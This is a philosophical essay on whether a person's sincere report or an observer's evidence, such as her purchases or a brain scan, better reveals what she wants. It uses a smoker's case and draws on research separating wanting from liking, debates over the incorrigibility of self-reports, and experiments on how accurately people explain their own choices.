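# Whether a person's own report or an observer's evidence should settle what that person wants

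## The dispute, and the different things wanting can mean

The usual way to find out what a person wants is to ask her. Psychologists, economists, doctors and neuroscientists can also watch what she chooses, or record her brain activity while she looks at the thing in question. Sometimes this evidence conflicts with her answer. Somebody then has to judge which is the better guide to what she wants, and whether anyone may act on the evidence against her word. Philosophers, courts and scientists in several fields have worked on parts of this problem, often with different ideas of what a want is.

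A woman says she wants to stop smoking, but she buys a packet of cigarettes every day. When researchers scan her brain while showing her pictures of cigarettes, regions that respond to rewards become strongly active. Her statement is a self-report, meaning what a person sincerely says she wants in speech, in writing or on a questionnaire. A researcher who concludes from the purchases or the scan that she wants to go on smoking relies on an observer's model. This is any method, used by a human or a machine, of inferring what a person wants from evidence other than her current self-report. In everyday life most people would take her word, because they grant one another first-person authority, the presumption that a sincere statement about one's own mind is true unless there is good reason to doubt it. The dispute is over whether the purchases and the scan are good reason to doubt her statement.

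Readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and decision-making, argued over this in May 2011. Luke Muehlhauser had published *The Neuroscience of Desire* there, a summary of research on how brains value options, and on 24 May he followed it with a post about how poorly people know their own motives. He argued that if someone rebuilt the world to match what people say they want, people would be unlikely to get what they really want. He thought that inferring desires from behaviour alone would probably fail too, and he proposed using neuroscience to work out the algorithms by which the brain produces motivation. One commenter found this bizarre and asked whether there was any argument for the claim that a person really wants what the technician running the scanner says they want, whatever the person says or does. The commenter also asked what definitions of "really" and "want" would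 make the claim true.

Muehlhauser's earlier summary treated desire as a cause of decisions and set aside desire as an emotion. He cited more than a dozen studies in which activity in two brain areas, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, tracked the value of very different goods on one common scale. On that definition, a want is a quantity in the brain that influences choices but doesn't always match them. The neurons involved behave partly at random, so a person facing two options of nearly equal value sometimes takes the one she values less. This implies that a technician with good enough equipment would be well placed to say what she wants.

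But this is a decision about how to use a word, which no measurement can settle. Another participant illustrated this with an invented case in which aliens have fitted a person's brain with a control device. Her actions seem random but turn out to serve the invasion of Moldova, although the thought of an invaded Moldova appeals to her no more than the alternatives. She is pursuing the invasion in one sense, but in another sense, which seems at least as important, she does not care about it.

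### Six senses of "want"

Ordinary speech rarely separates these senses because they usually go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for it if she has to wait, find the thought of it pleasant, keep thinking about it and judge it a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire, and there is a theory for each effect. The smoker has some of these effects without the others, so anyone who makes a claim about what she wants has to say which effect they mean before others can check it.

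She might be speaking of a felt desire, a conscious urge. Some philosophers take desiring to be nothing more than being disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure. Part of Galen Strawson's argument for this was that creatures with no disposition to act could still be pleased or displeased by how things turn out, and would then seem to have desires. A claim about felt desire is true if the person has the experience, and nobody is better placed to know that than she is. But she knows this only about what she feels at the time. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) mentions flight attendants who smoke, who typically feel no craving during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, and begin to crave a cigarette towards the end of it. An attendant who said in mid-flight that she had no desire for a cigarette would be right, but her answer would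 be a poor guide to how she would feel on landing.

A thing's motivational pull is distinct from the feeling of wanting it. Robinson and Berridge use the term incentive salience for the process by which the brain's dopamine systems make a reward, or a cue for one, attract attention and effort. Berridge (2018) puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means this underlying process, which may or may not be conscious, rather than the feeling.

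The evidence for treating this pull as distinct comes from experiments that separated it from liking. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe tests of that belief on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones much as human infants do. Drugs that block dopamine receptors left the lip-licking unchanged. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they showed normal signs of liking when an experimenter infused a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine systems made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign of liking it more. In later studies of people, suppressing dopamine reduced how much they said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's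 disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. According to Berridge and Robinson's *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), liking depends on smaller and more fragile brain systems that do not need dopamine.

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction builds on this distinction. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people over-reactive to drug cues, and the change can outlast the drug use by months or years. The drug's pull grows while their liking for it stays the same or declines, which would help explain why people become addicted to nicotine, a drug that gives little pleasure. Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory, and other researchers attribute addiction mainly to avoiding withdrawal distress,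 to habit or to weakened self-control. The separation of wanting from liking does not depend on which theory of addiction is right, because the evidence from the rats and the Parkinson's patients does not involve addiction.

A claim that something pulls a person is true if a cue for it, or the thought of it, makes her readier to pursue it, whether or not she notices. An observer may know more about this than she does. Robinson and Berridge retell an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine and another for saline. On one day the cocaine dose was too low to produce any feeling or any measurable effect on the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons gave only saline and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they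 described as a placebo, but would not work for a real placebo. A sceptic could call this learned button-pressing rather than wanting, but the users were still mistaken about their own behaviour, and anyone with the record could see the pattern they had missed.

The smoker's scan is evidence of pull, but it is not conclusive. Drug cues activate the dorsolateral striatum, and some researchers read activity there as a sign of habit, while Robinson and Berridge read it as a sign of motivation. People with addictions also often respond less to drug cues in a laboratory where they do not expect to get the drug, so a weak response in the scanner would be poor evidence that cigarettes have no pull on the smoker at home.

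Timothy Schroeder's philosophical theory of desire would let the technician claim more. On this theory, to desire something is to use one's representation of it to drive the unconscious learning that the brain's reward system carries out. If he is right, brain evidence bears on desire itself, and action and feeling are only the usual effects of desire. The drawback is that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry rates this the least plausible of the theories before the science is considered, since nobody gets the idea of desire from being taught about reward-based learning.

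The most widely held theory defines wanting in terms of action. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but people also want things they are not trying to get at the moment, such as a mango when the shop is far away. Defenders of the theory therefore define wanting something as a disposition to do whatever one believes will probably bring it about. The reference to belief excludes mere tics, such as stuttering, which a person can have a tendency to do without wanting to. It also excludes the cigarettes a smoker lights most absent-mindedly. Robinson and Berridge quote an author who had just finished an apple and was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking, when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking at that moment. The author had lit the cigarette out of habit.

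Whether a claim of this kind is true depends on how the person would act across a range of circumstances, including some that have never arisen. An observer with a year of receipts is well placed to know how a smoker acts on ordinary days near a shop. The smoker is better placed to know what she believes, and the theory needs that too, because someone who thinks nicotine patches do not work will not buy them however much she wants to stop. So it is too quick to say that if she wanted to stop, she would. She can have a disposition to smoke and a weaker disposition to quit that shows only when quitting gets easier. The receipts do suggest that her desire for cigarettes is the stronger one, since she buys them day after day.

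A person may also want something in the sense that she judges it worth having. Some philosophers have proposed that desiring a thing just is believing it good. Others say that the thing must appear good to her, which takes more than belief, since a person can believe that a thing is good without being attracted to it. Against the first view, David Lewis showed that the thesis that a rational person is motivated to make a proposition true to the degree that she believes it good leads to inconsistencies within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational belief and rational motivation change differently as she revises her views. Several philosophers have since reformulated the thesis to avoid this result. Whoever is right, it is safer to treat the smoker's judgement that quitting would be best and her motivation to quit as separate facts. She is the best source on her judgement. An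 observer can check it only indirectly, for example by asking for her reasons or hearing what she tells her children about smoking. Her purchases are weak evidence of it, because people buy many things they think they would be better off without.

Some wants are about other wants. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is the standard source on these, and Sider sets out the vocabulary in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have such a desire. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and who wants the desire to refrain to be his will. He contrasted this addict with a "wanton", who has no preference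 about which of his desires moves him. The unwilling addict can sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own.

If the smoker resembles the unwilling addict, "I want to stop" states her second-order volition, and each time she smokes, her will is not the will she wants. Her own report is again the main evidence, but her conduct also matters. Asking a friend to hide the lighter or crossing the road to avoid the tobacconist would support what she says, while years without any such step would count against it.

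The remaining sense of wanting is her extrapolated preference, which is what she would want under improved conditions, such as fuller information or longer reflection. Murphy (1999) compares theories of well-being that count these hypothetical desires with a simpler theory that counts only actual ones. Her doctor may know more about the information and she may know more about herself, but both have to estimate what she would want under those conditions, because nobody can observe it.

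### When a conflict is real

Most of the disagreement in the smoker's case disappears once we distinguish the senses of "wanting". Her statement that she wants to quit is true if she judges quitting worthwhile and wants the desire to quit to govern what she does. Her purchases are good evidence that on ordinary days she is more disposed to smoke than not to. The scan is fair evidence that cigarettes exert a pull on her. These can all be true together, and Robinson and Berridge's account of addiction describes this combination, in which people have intense urges to take a drug, "often despite a sincere desire to quit". Because the scan measures pull, a researcher could not conclude from it what she really wants.

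This scan could not have picked up her desire to stop in any case. Pull attaches to cues, whereas ordinary wanting has a goal that the person can put into words. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* takes this contrast from Berridge and Robinson. The philosopher Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, likewise distinguishes desires that consist of feeling from goal states, which he thinks many philosophers confuse with them. A photograph of a cigarette is a cue for smoking, but there is no comparable photograph of having stopped. A procedure that shows her only cigarettes will therefore find evidence of her desire to smoke and none of her desire to stop, however strong that desire may be.

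Part of the conflict is also between two of her own statements. When she asks for a packet of cigarettes at six in the evening, she is reporting what she wants just as much as when she talks to the researcher at ten in the morning. An observer who sides with the purchases is therefore partly choosing one of her self-reports over the other.

A conflict is real when the report and the model give incompatible answers about the same want at the same time. If a smoker says that cigarettes no longer attract her, but one on her kitchen table still grabs her attention, the disagreement is about pull. If she says that she would use nicotine patches if they were free, but doesn't use them when a clinic offers them free, the disagreement is about a disposition. One of the LessWrong participants proposed a test of this second kind. Alice longs to make a living as a writer but always has a reason not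 to start, while Bob thinks that being a writer would be cool but has no plans to become one. They do the same amount of writing, though most people would say that Alice wants it more. The participant suggested making writing easier and seeing whether Alice takes it up. The result would be evidence about her disposition to write but not about her longing, since she could go on longing for a career that she never begins.

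Some people deny that a person's report can ever be wrong in such conflicts. The LessWrong post *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* rejects every argument that someone is wrong about what she wants. Its example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain to produce pleasure. It disputes the argument that people who refuse wireheading would prefer it if they knew what it felt like, on the grounds that minds do not automatically crave whatever feels good. People enjoy a meal and then stop eating, for example. This is a fair objection to inferring a want from a pleasure, and it agrees with the evidence that liking and wanting are separable, but it does not support the claim that people can never be mistaken about what they want. A commenter pointed out that if that claim were true, "I thought I wanted that, but now I know that I didn't" would have to be a lie. Another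 answered that people who say this have usually mispredicted what they would want later, and can still know what they want now. This answer works well for felt desires, but not for dispositions, where the claim is partly about what the person would do in other circumstances, or for the cocaine users, who were wrong about what they had just been choosing.

### Knowing better and having the final say

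Even if the model is right about one of the smoker's wants and she is wrong, who should decide what happens next is a separate question. Evidential authority means being the more reliable source on what a person wants. The final say is the right to decide which account of her wants people act on, whoever is more reliable. An app that logs her purchases might predict better than she can whether she will buy a packet tomorrow, and it would then have evidential authority on that point. But that would give her doctor no reason to cancel her treatment for giving up smoking. Cancelling it would be an override, which means acting on the model's account of her wants against her present report. To justify that, the doctor would need to show that the app is accurate and also explain why a disposition to buy cigarettes, or a pull towards them, is the want that should govern her treatment when she has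 asked for help in resisting it.

A participant in the 2011 discussion made the related argument that even if their own motives were a partly random jumble, that would give them no obvious reason to look up a brain readout and follow it against what seemed right to them. A person can accept everything the technician reports about her and still ask why she should act on it.

Who has the better evidence about what a person wants also depends on what "want" means, so the meaning has to be fixed first. The same woman can be the best source on her own judgement, a worse source than an observer on what she will buy next month, and no better than her doctor on what she would want if she knew more.

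After that, someone judging such a conflict should ask whether a scan could count against a sincere report even in principle, because if it could not, there would be no reason to look further into brain evidence. The judge should then check how accurate people are about wants of that kind, and how much anyone can infer about those wants from choices and from brain activity. If the report and the model still disagree, the judge has to work out whether the model has detected something the person missed or is wrong, and then test that explanation. One LessWrong reader doubted that any such test could be grounded once speech and behaviour were both under suspicion. What the person would want with better information is a separate question, and the answer affects whether to override her, defer to her or ask her again. People who cannot answer, such as unconscious patients, have to be considered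 separately because they give no present report that a model could contradict.

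## Whether a brain scan could ever overrule a sincere report

Suppose the smoker says in a scanner that she feels no craving, but the technician, who has scanned thousands of smokers, says she has one. Philosophers argued about such conflicts in the 1960s, though their usual example was pain and the instrument was imaginary. Some thought a person's sincere report of her own experience could not be wrong. If they were right, a scan that contradicted her report would only show that something was wrong with the scan.

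### The dispute over pain

The argument grew out of the identity theory, the view that sensations are brain processes. Smart defended this theory in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) against the view that "I am in pain" reports something irreducibly mental. On his analysis, "I have a pain" means roughly that something is going on in the speaker like what goes on when a pin pricks her. As Cohen explains in *Mind-Body Identity, Incorrigibility and Conceptual Revision* (1973), this mattered because the speaker reports a likeness without saying what the process is, so science could discover that it is a brain process.

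Kurt Baier argued in *Smart on sensations* (1962) that pain cannot be a brain process, because a person who sincerely says she is in pain cannot be mistaken, whereas anyone who makes a claim about a brain process can be. He allowed that a perfected electroencephalograph (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, might one day expose people who lied about their pain. But he thought the device could never show that a sincere person was mistaken, because it made no sense to say that someone only believes she is in pain.

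Norman Malcolm spelled out the underlying assumption that other people can doubt whether a man is in pain, find out that he is, and be wrong about it, while the man himself can do none of these things. Cohen calls these three claims the thesis of incorrigibility and applies it only to states with a felt quality, not to beliefs, desires or attitudes. So even the strongest defence of the person's word in this debate covers only one sense of wanting, the conscious urge.

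Smart had expected such an objection. In 1959 he accepted that people talk about sensations and brain processes by different rules, and that a person's word settles what she feels as long as nobody has a better way to tell, but he thought better brain science might change the rules. He answered Baier in the same volume of the journal, and in a book the next year he denied that reports of sensations are incorrigible.

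D. M. Armstrong made the fullest case for that denial. He held that introspection is a brain mechanism that tracks a person's other mental states, much as another mechanism tracks the position of her limbs. As McGeer explains in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), this makes a person's pain and her belief that she is in pain two separate states, linked only because the first normally causes the second. Any causal link can fail, so she could believe that she was in pain when she was not.

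This works only if the two states are separate. Sydney Shoemaker held that they are not, because a sincere statement that one is in pain is logically sufficient for its truth. He was describing how people use the word "pain", and he may well have described it correctly. But if a mechanism produces the statement, that mechanism can still break down, and a rule about words would only stop people from calling the result a mistake.

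In 1966 the psychologist Paul Meehl took up the question by imagining a device, the autocerebroscope, that shows a person her own brain states as they occur. The smoker could watch the display while attending to her own feelings and look for a mismatch herself, without a technician. Cohen lists Meehl with Smart and Armstrong among those who denied that reports of experience are incorrigible.

If the display showed a craving and the smoker noticed none, she would be like the trainee pilot McGeer describes, whose instruments contradict her bodily sense of how the aircraft is flying. The pilot should believe the instruments. But engineers can check flight instruments against the aircraft's position, whereas the makers of an autocerebroscope would have to learn what a craving looks like on the display largely by asking people what they felt. The device could overrule one of the smoker's reports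 only by relying on many others, including her own earlier ones.

### What a single conflict would prove

Several philosophers thought that a brain scan could overrule a sincere report. Cohen calls their reasoning the EEG argument and states it as follows. Suppose scientists have a well-confirmed theory of which brain processes accompany which sensations. Someone sincerely says she has no pain, but her EEG shows the process that accompanies pain. Other people's reports rarely conflict with the theory in this way. It would then be rational to override her report, although she might still turn out to be right.

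Cohen asks why we shouldn't conclude instead that the theory is defective. If chemists found a piece of metal with every known property of copper except high conductivity, they could reasonably count it as an exception to the law that copper conducts well. Defenders of the EEG argument reply that a central scientific theory cannot collapse because of one person's remark. Cohen answers that it wouldn't have to, because the law linking pain to one brain process is a small part of the theory. That law might be false only because nobody had yet noticed a condition under which the same process produces a feeling that closely resembles pain. The sensible response would be to look for what was different about her.

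Rorty, who defended his own version of the identity theory, proposed another way to side with the instrument, by saying that she had misused the word "pain". Nobody could rule that out for certain, but Cohen points out that this is no reason to believe it. If she has used the word correctly for years and is not behaving like someone in pain, she knows what it means.

Cohen is right that when a report and a brain reading conflict, the conflict alone gives no reason to believe one over the other. But he also argued that even a well-confirmed theory would give no special reason to treat a sincere report as a mistake. That is harder to accept, because an observer may have more to go on than the conflict. McGeer says that to defeat a person's word about herself, others need strong evidence against it and a reasonable account of how she got it wrong. Cohen's imagined EEG provides only the evidence.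 A scan that also showed why the smoker had failed to notice her craving would be much harder to dismiss.

### Rorty's reason for thinking the rule could change

By 1970 Richard Rorty had moved to a different account of why people defer to reports of experience. According to Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, Rorty defined a person's belief as incorrigible at a given time if no accepted procedure could make it rational for others to believe the opposite. She may be wrong about her pain, but nobody has an accepted way of correcting her. This incorrigibility depends on current practice, and it would end if scientists developed a procedure good enough for people to accept.

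Rorty expected a change in who gets believed. He also thought that people might eventually talk about brain processes instead of sensations, as they had stopped talking about demons once they could talk about germs and hallucinations. Cohen objected that Rorty was judging all talk by scientific standards such as simplicity and predictive power, when talk about sensations also lets people ask questions about themselves that have no place in brain science. The objection has some force against abolishing the vocabulary, but less against correcting a particular statement, because people can accept the correction and still use the word "craving" as they always have.

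Rorty divided the mind into events, such as thoughts and sensations, and features, such as beliefs, emotions, intentions and desires. As Tortoreto notes, he applied incorrigibility only to the events, so on his view a person's reports of her desires were open to correction even without any advance in science. The philosopher Katalin Farkas gives an everyday reason for leaving some states out: a person can be wrong about whether she loves someone. A craving involves both an event and a feature. The urge that the smoker feels at this moment is an event, and under present practice her report of it is accepted as final. Her readiness to be drawn to a cigarette is a feature that lasts through hours in which she feels no urge, and on Rorty's view her reports about it were always open to correction.

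### Three other grounds for taking her word

Later philosophers tried to explain first-person authority without claiming that people have an especially accurate view of their own minds. If they succeeded, evidence that people make mistakes when they introspect would not by itself remove that authority.

Donald Davidson's explanation was that anyone who interprets a speaker has to presume that she usually knows her own mind. A hearer can work out what her words mean only by assuming that she generally uses them consistently and knows what she means by them. If she knows what a sentence means and knows that she holds it true, she knows what she believes. The hearer has to interpret her words and may misunderstand them.

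A commenter on the LessWrong post *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* suspected that people cannot be completely wrong about their own values, and offered an analogy. Someone who thinks that penguins are tiny insects burrowing in the Sahara is hardly mistaken about penguins, because he is not talking about penguins at all. The commenter admitted that the analogy did not quite work.

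Davidson's argument rules out the claim, which a technician might make, that people are usually wrong about what they want. If they were, nobody could tell what their words for wants meant, and researchers could not use those words to label brain scans. But the presumption is only that people are usually right, so an observer can still correct a particular statement about a craving or a considered aim.

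Richard Moran's explanation is that people often answer a question about their own minds by making up their minds. Someone who wonders whether she believes that a war is coming thinks about the state of the world rather than searching herself for a belief, and the conclusion she reaches is her belief. In his view, a person who declares a belief speaks as the one who decides what she believes, rather than as "an expert witness to a realm of psychological facts" (quoted in McGeer).

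Moran supports this by imagining a woman who perceives everything in her own mind perfectly but cannot affect any of it. She would be a perfect authority on her mental states, as a telepath would be, but McGeer agrees with Moran that something would be badly wrong with her. Her beliefs and desires would come and go regardless of what she concluded about them, so her accuracy would not give her the kind of authority that people normally have over their own minds.

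Moran's account fits a considered aim well. If the smoker thinks the matter through and concludes that she will stop, her statement partly creates the aim it describes. If a technician had predicted a different answer from a scan taken a minute earlier, that would not show that she was wrong. The account does not fit a craving, because it requires a desire to respond to her sense of what is worth pursuing, and a craving may be just as strong after she has decided that it is bad to have. She can produce or suppress a desire by other means, such as drugs or training, but Moran says that she is still passive towards the result.

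McGeer agrees with Moran that authority over one's mind comes from being able to shape it, but she thinks his account is incomplete. Making a decision isn't enough to have a full-blown desire, which is a complex disposition to think, feel, speak and act. After the smoker has made up her mind, she may have to work at becoming someone who wants to quit. On McGeer's account, people make their self-descriptions true by living up to them. They treat these descriptions as commitments, and when their conduct doesn't match, they change their behaviour, explain the lapse or take the statement back.

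McGeer's main example is the Reverend Farebrother in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who has resolved to help the weak-willed young Fred Vincy keep the woman they both love. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin himself. He keeps his resolution by telling Fred about the temptation, so that Fred will hold him to it. Moran would have to say that Farebrother is managing his desires from outside, while McGeer sees him as exercising authority over his own mind. McGeer's reading is more convincing, because few people could keep a hard resolution by reasoning alone.

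McGeer's account covers more of what the smoker might say than Moran's does. "I want to quit" can be true of her while she still strongly craves cigarettes, as long as she is doing something to live up to it. A scan taken on the day she says it could not refute her, but a year in which she neither tried to quit nor admitted failing might. The account applies to cravings only indirectly. The smoker may weaken them over some months by avoiding certain places and thoughts, but saying "I feel no craving" does not make it true now. McGeer also warns that reasoning can be a means of self-deception, so even a carefully considered statement about oneself may be false.

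### Authority without immunity

In *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, Schwitzgebel (2006) denies that anyone has the kind of authority Baier defended. He argues that people can be as wrong about their experience as about the objects they see, and perhaps more easily. His example is someone who says her whole field of vision is full of stable, photographic detail, which he thinks is false. He compares a person describing her experience to a sincere eyewitness in court. The court should listen to her carefully, and nobody else may decide what her testimony is, but the events may have happened differently.

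Schwitzgebel was arguing against Daniel Dennett, who agreed that people make mistakes about their experience but at one point compared their authority over it to a novelist's authority over a story. Nobody can tell Conan Doyle that he has the colour of Sherlock Holmes's chair wrong. Schwitzgebel replied that Doyle cannot be wrong because there is no chair, whereas people who describe their experience are trying to report something real.

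Dennett also suggested that reports of experience might be incorrigible in Rorty's sense. Schwitzgebel replies with a story about an island that only one person has visited. She describes the inside of a flower she saw there, but experts know that similar flowers on nearby islands all differ from her description in one feature. They have good theoretical reasons to think this feature hardly varies between species, and they can explain how an amateur would misperceive it. It may then be most reasonable to correct her, even if she objects strongly and nobody else has seen the flower.

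The story supplies what the EEG argument lacked. For the smoker who reports no craving, the corresponding evidence would be a brain pattern that almost always accompanies reported cravings, both in other people and in her. We would also need good reason to think that she is no exception and an explanation of why she missed the craving, such as that she was concentrating on the technician's questions. Schwitzgebel does not show that any existing scan meets these conditions. His argument also concerns conscious experience and does not refute Moran and McGeer's main point, because a person who decides to stop smoking creates that aim by deciding, unlike a witness, who only describes events.

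### An implanted aim

In the Moldova example from the 2011 LessWrong discussion, aliens secretly use a device to steer a person's acts towards an invasion. The example tests these views on an aim she rejects. Suppose a scan finds the device and shows what it is doing. Does she want the invasion?

On the usual theory of desire as a disposition, she probably does not want the invasion of Moldova, because that theory takes her beliefs into account and she has no idea that her acts have anything to do with it. A technician could test this by telling her which acts help the invasion. If she then stops, the acts were closer to a tic than to the pursuit of a goal. If she carries on and keeps finding new excuses, there is a better case that she is disposed to bring the invasion about, and that she was wrong to call her behaviour random.

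Even then, she could truthfully say that she does not care about the invasion, if she means that she sees nothing good in it and wants no part of it. Moran would say that she is alienated from the aim because it does not respond to her reasons. McGeer's account supports a similar conclusion, since the woman makes no commitment to the invasion and would presumably try to get rid of the device if she learned of it. Another participant in the discussion likewise suggested that she would prefer the aliens to switch it off.

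The commenter who invented the case also asked whether it would matter if the device were in orbit instead of in her head. It is hard to see why it should, since her acts and beliefs would be the same. Finding a cause inside someone's skull is therefore not enough to show that its aim is hers. An aim can also be someone's own even if it has an outside origin. Others in the discussion noticed that evolution can replace the aliens in the example, and many people's love for their children has an evolutionary history that they never chose. They feel that love and would not give it up if they learned where it came from, whereas she neither feels nor accepts the aim that the aliens gave her.

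### Being wrong about liking but not about wanting

According to the wireheading post, people can be wrong about what they will like but not about what they want. If someone refuses to try something and asks for more once she has tried it, then on this view the experience has changed her brain and given her a new preference, so her refusal was not a mistake.

One reader objected with the example of a man who doesn't want to try sushi until a friend talks him into it, and who then eats it all the time. It is natural to say that he was wrong not to want it. The reader contrasted him with a committed vegetarian who is made to eat beef and, to his great distress, finds it so delicious that he can't stop. The vegetarian was right not to want beef, however much he likes it. Another reader suggested that the first man's mistake was expecting to find sushi disgusting. People who refuse wireheading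 may correctly expect to enjoy it enormously and still refuse.

A third reader imagined someone choosing between two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream. She picks the red one because she likes red, but a well-informed AI tells her that she would pick the blue one if she knew how they tasted. The reader suggested that she would then switch. The post's author agreed that he would switch in her place, but said that his underlying preference, for the ice cream he would enjoy more, would have been the same throughout.

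This is a good answer for the ice cream, and it limits what a scan could show by predicting pleasure. If a scan showed that she would enjoy the blue flavour more, it would correct her expectation and give her a reason to change her order, but it would not show that she had been wrong to say she wanted the red one. The post's general claim still fails where the want is a disposition.

### Listening when the scanner is perfect

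There might be reasons to keep listening to people even if scanners made no mistakes. *On the Nontechnical Limits of Brain Imaging* (2020) argues that a scan and a statement provide different kinds of information. Asserting something is an act, and a scanner detects brain activity that accompanies the act. People do not usually make a second, silent assertion when they speak, so there is no inner version for the scanner to detect instead.

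The argument draws on Moran's work on testimony. When someone tells a friend that it is cold outside, she takes some responsibility for what the friend believes. The friend might have become just as certain by watching her put on a coat, but she would not have given her word. Similarly, someone who says she intends to quit takes some responsibility for her hearer's belief that she does. A forecast based on her habits doesn't provide that assurance, even if the forecast is more reliable.

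The paper also cites the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks that people tend to act on the feelings they believe they have as well as on those they actually have. Whether a man behaves angrily depends partly on whether he has told himself that he is angry. A perfect reading of his anger would therefore not fully predict what he will do, unless it also included his view of himself.

These are good reasons to keep asking people what they want, but they don't show that the answers are true. A smoker who says she feels no craving can take responsibility for the statement and still be wrong. The paper claims only that there is "a serious chance" that scanning cannot replace ordinary assertion. Whether people have a moral right to be believed is a separate question.

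### Which wants a scan could correct

A scan could most plausibly correct a person's report about pull. A person can have it without feeling it, and she does not create it by describing it, so neither Baier's argument nor Moran's applies. If the smoker says that cigarettes no longer pull at her, a good enough scan could show that they still do.

A scan could in principle correct a person about a felt craving too, but the standard of evidence should be much higher. She is reporting something she is conscious of now, and researchers interpret scans largely on the basis of reports like hers. If a scan conflicted with her report and nothing explained how she was mistaken, that would be a reason to ask her again and to check the equipment.

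A scan might also contradict what she says about how she would act, for instance that she would turn down a cigarette at a party. Her knowledge of herself is the only reason to trust such a statement, though offering her a cigarette at a party would test it more directly than a scan would.

A scan could correct much less when she says, after thinking about it, that quitting would be best and that she wants this aim to govern what she does. A scan could perhaps show that she was lying. If she is sincere, the strength of her cravings doesn't count against her report. She may be deceiving herself, but the evidence for that would come from how she lives over the following months.

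## How accurate people are about their own wants

Psychologists have tried to measure how often sincere reports are wrong, though most of their experiments score statements about something close to a want rather than the want itself. The smoker might say that she wants a cigarette now, that she wants it because work was stressful, that strength matters more to her than price when she picks a brand, and that she will enjoy it. She could be right about some of these and wrong about others. To score any of them, a researcher needs a criterion, which is an independent result that counts as the truth.

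### What people want now

Statements about present wants are the hardest to check for accuracy, because any measure of felt desire relies at some point on what people say. Researchers have therefore compared what people say with what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour towards something and also asked them how they felt about it.

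In one experiment, people did a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks, and the experimenters then asked them to do it again. Some were given a good reason, such as the importance of the research, while others were told little more than that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time and showed a weaker skin response, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. In another experiment, people with a phobia of snakes listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when a slide warned of a shock but stayed steady when they saw slides of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not heartbeats, but they reported no less fear.

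In most of the experiments in the review, people's behaviour changed without a significant change in what they said. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the investigators to ask how closely the two measures were correlated. Only three replied that they still had the data, and in all three the correlation was close to zero.

These experiments compared people's reports with their behaviour or bodily responses, which are better evidence of a disposition or a pull than of a feeling. A person can feel as frightened as before and still walk closer to the snake. The results suggest that people can miss changes in what they are ready to do. The cocaine users, for example, pressed one button more often without realising it. But the results don't show that people misreport what they feel. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their current sensations, and that they know their own emotions,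 evaluations and plans better than observers do. Their paper is therefore weak support for dismissing a person's statement of what she wants.

People are less reliable about what they used to want. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which tends to shift people's opinions towards the essay if they believe they wrote it freely. The students' opinions shifted, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones. The researchers checked these reports against the answers the students had given at the time. A control group remembered its own earlier answers accurately. If the smoker says that she has always wanted to quit, her claim about the past deserves less trust than her claim about what she wants now.

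### Why they chose it

Nisbett and Wilson are best known for their evidence about whether people know the reasons for their own responses. They varied one feature of a situation, observed whether people's responses changed, and then asked people whether that feature had influenced them. They judged the answers against the difference the feature had actually made.

In one study, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers,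 such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

People also cited causes that had no effect. When a power saw made a noise outside a room where students were watching a film, 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But the students who heard the noise rated the film no lower than students who watched without it.

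Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking inwards. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a file about a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence them.

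The influences that readers reported on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the real ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. The people who had not seen the file did just as well on intelligence, at 0.98, and just as badly on the rest. If the readers had been observing their own minds, they should have done better than people who were guessing.

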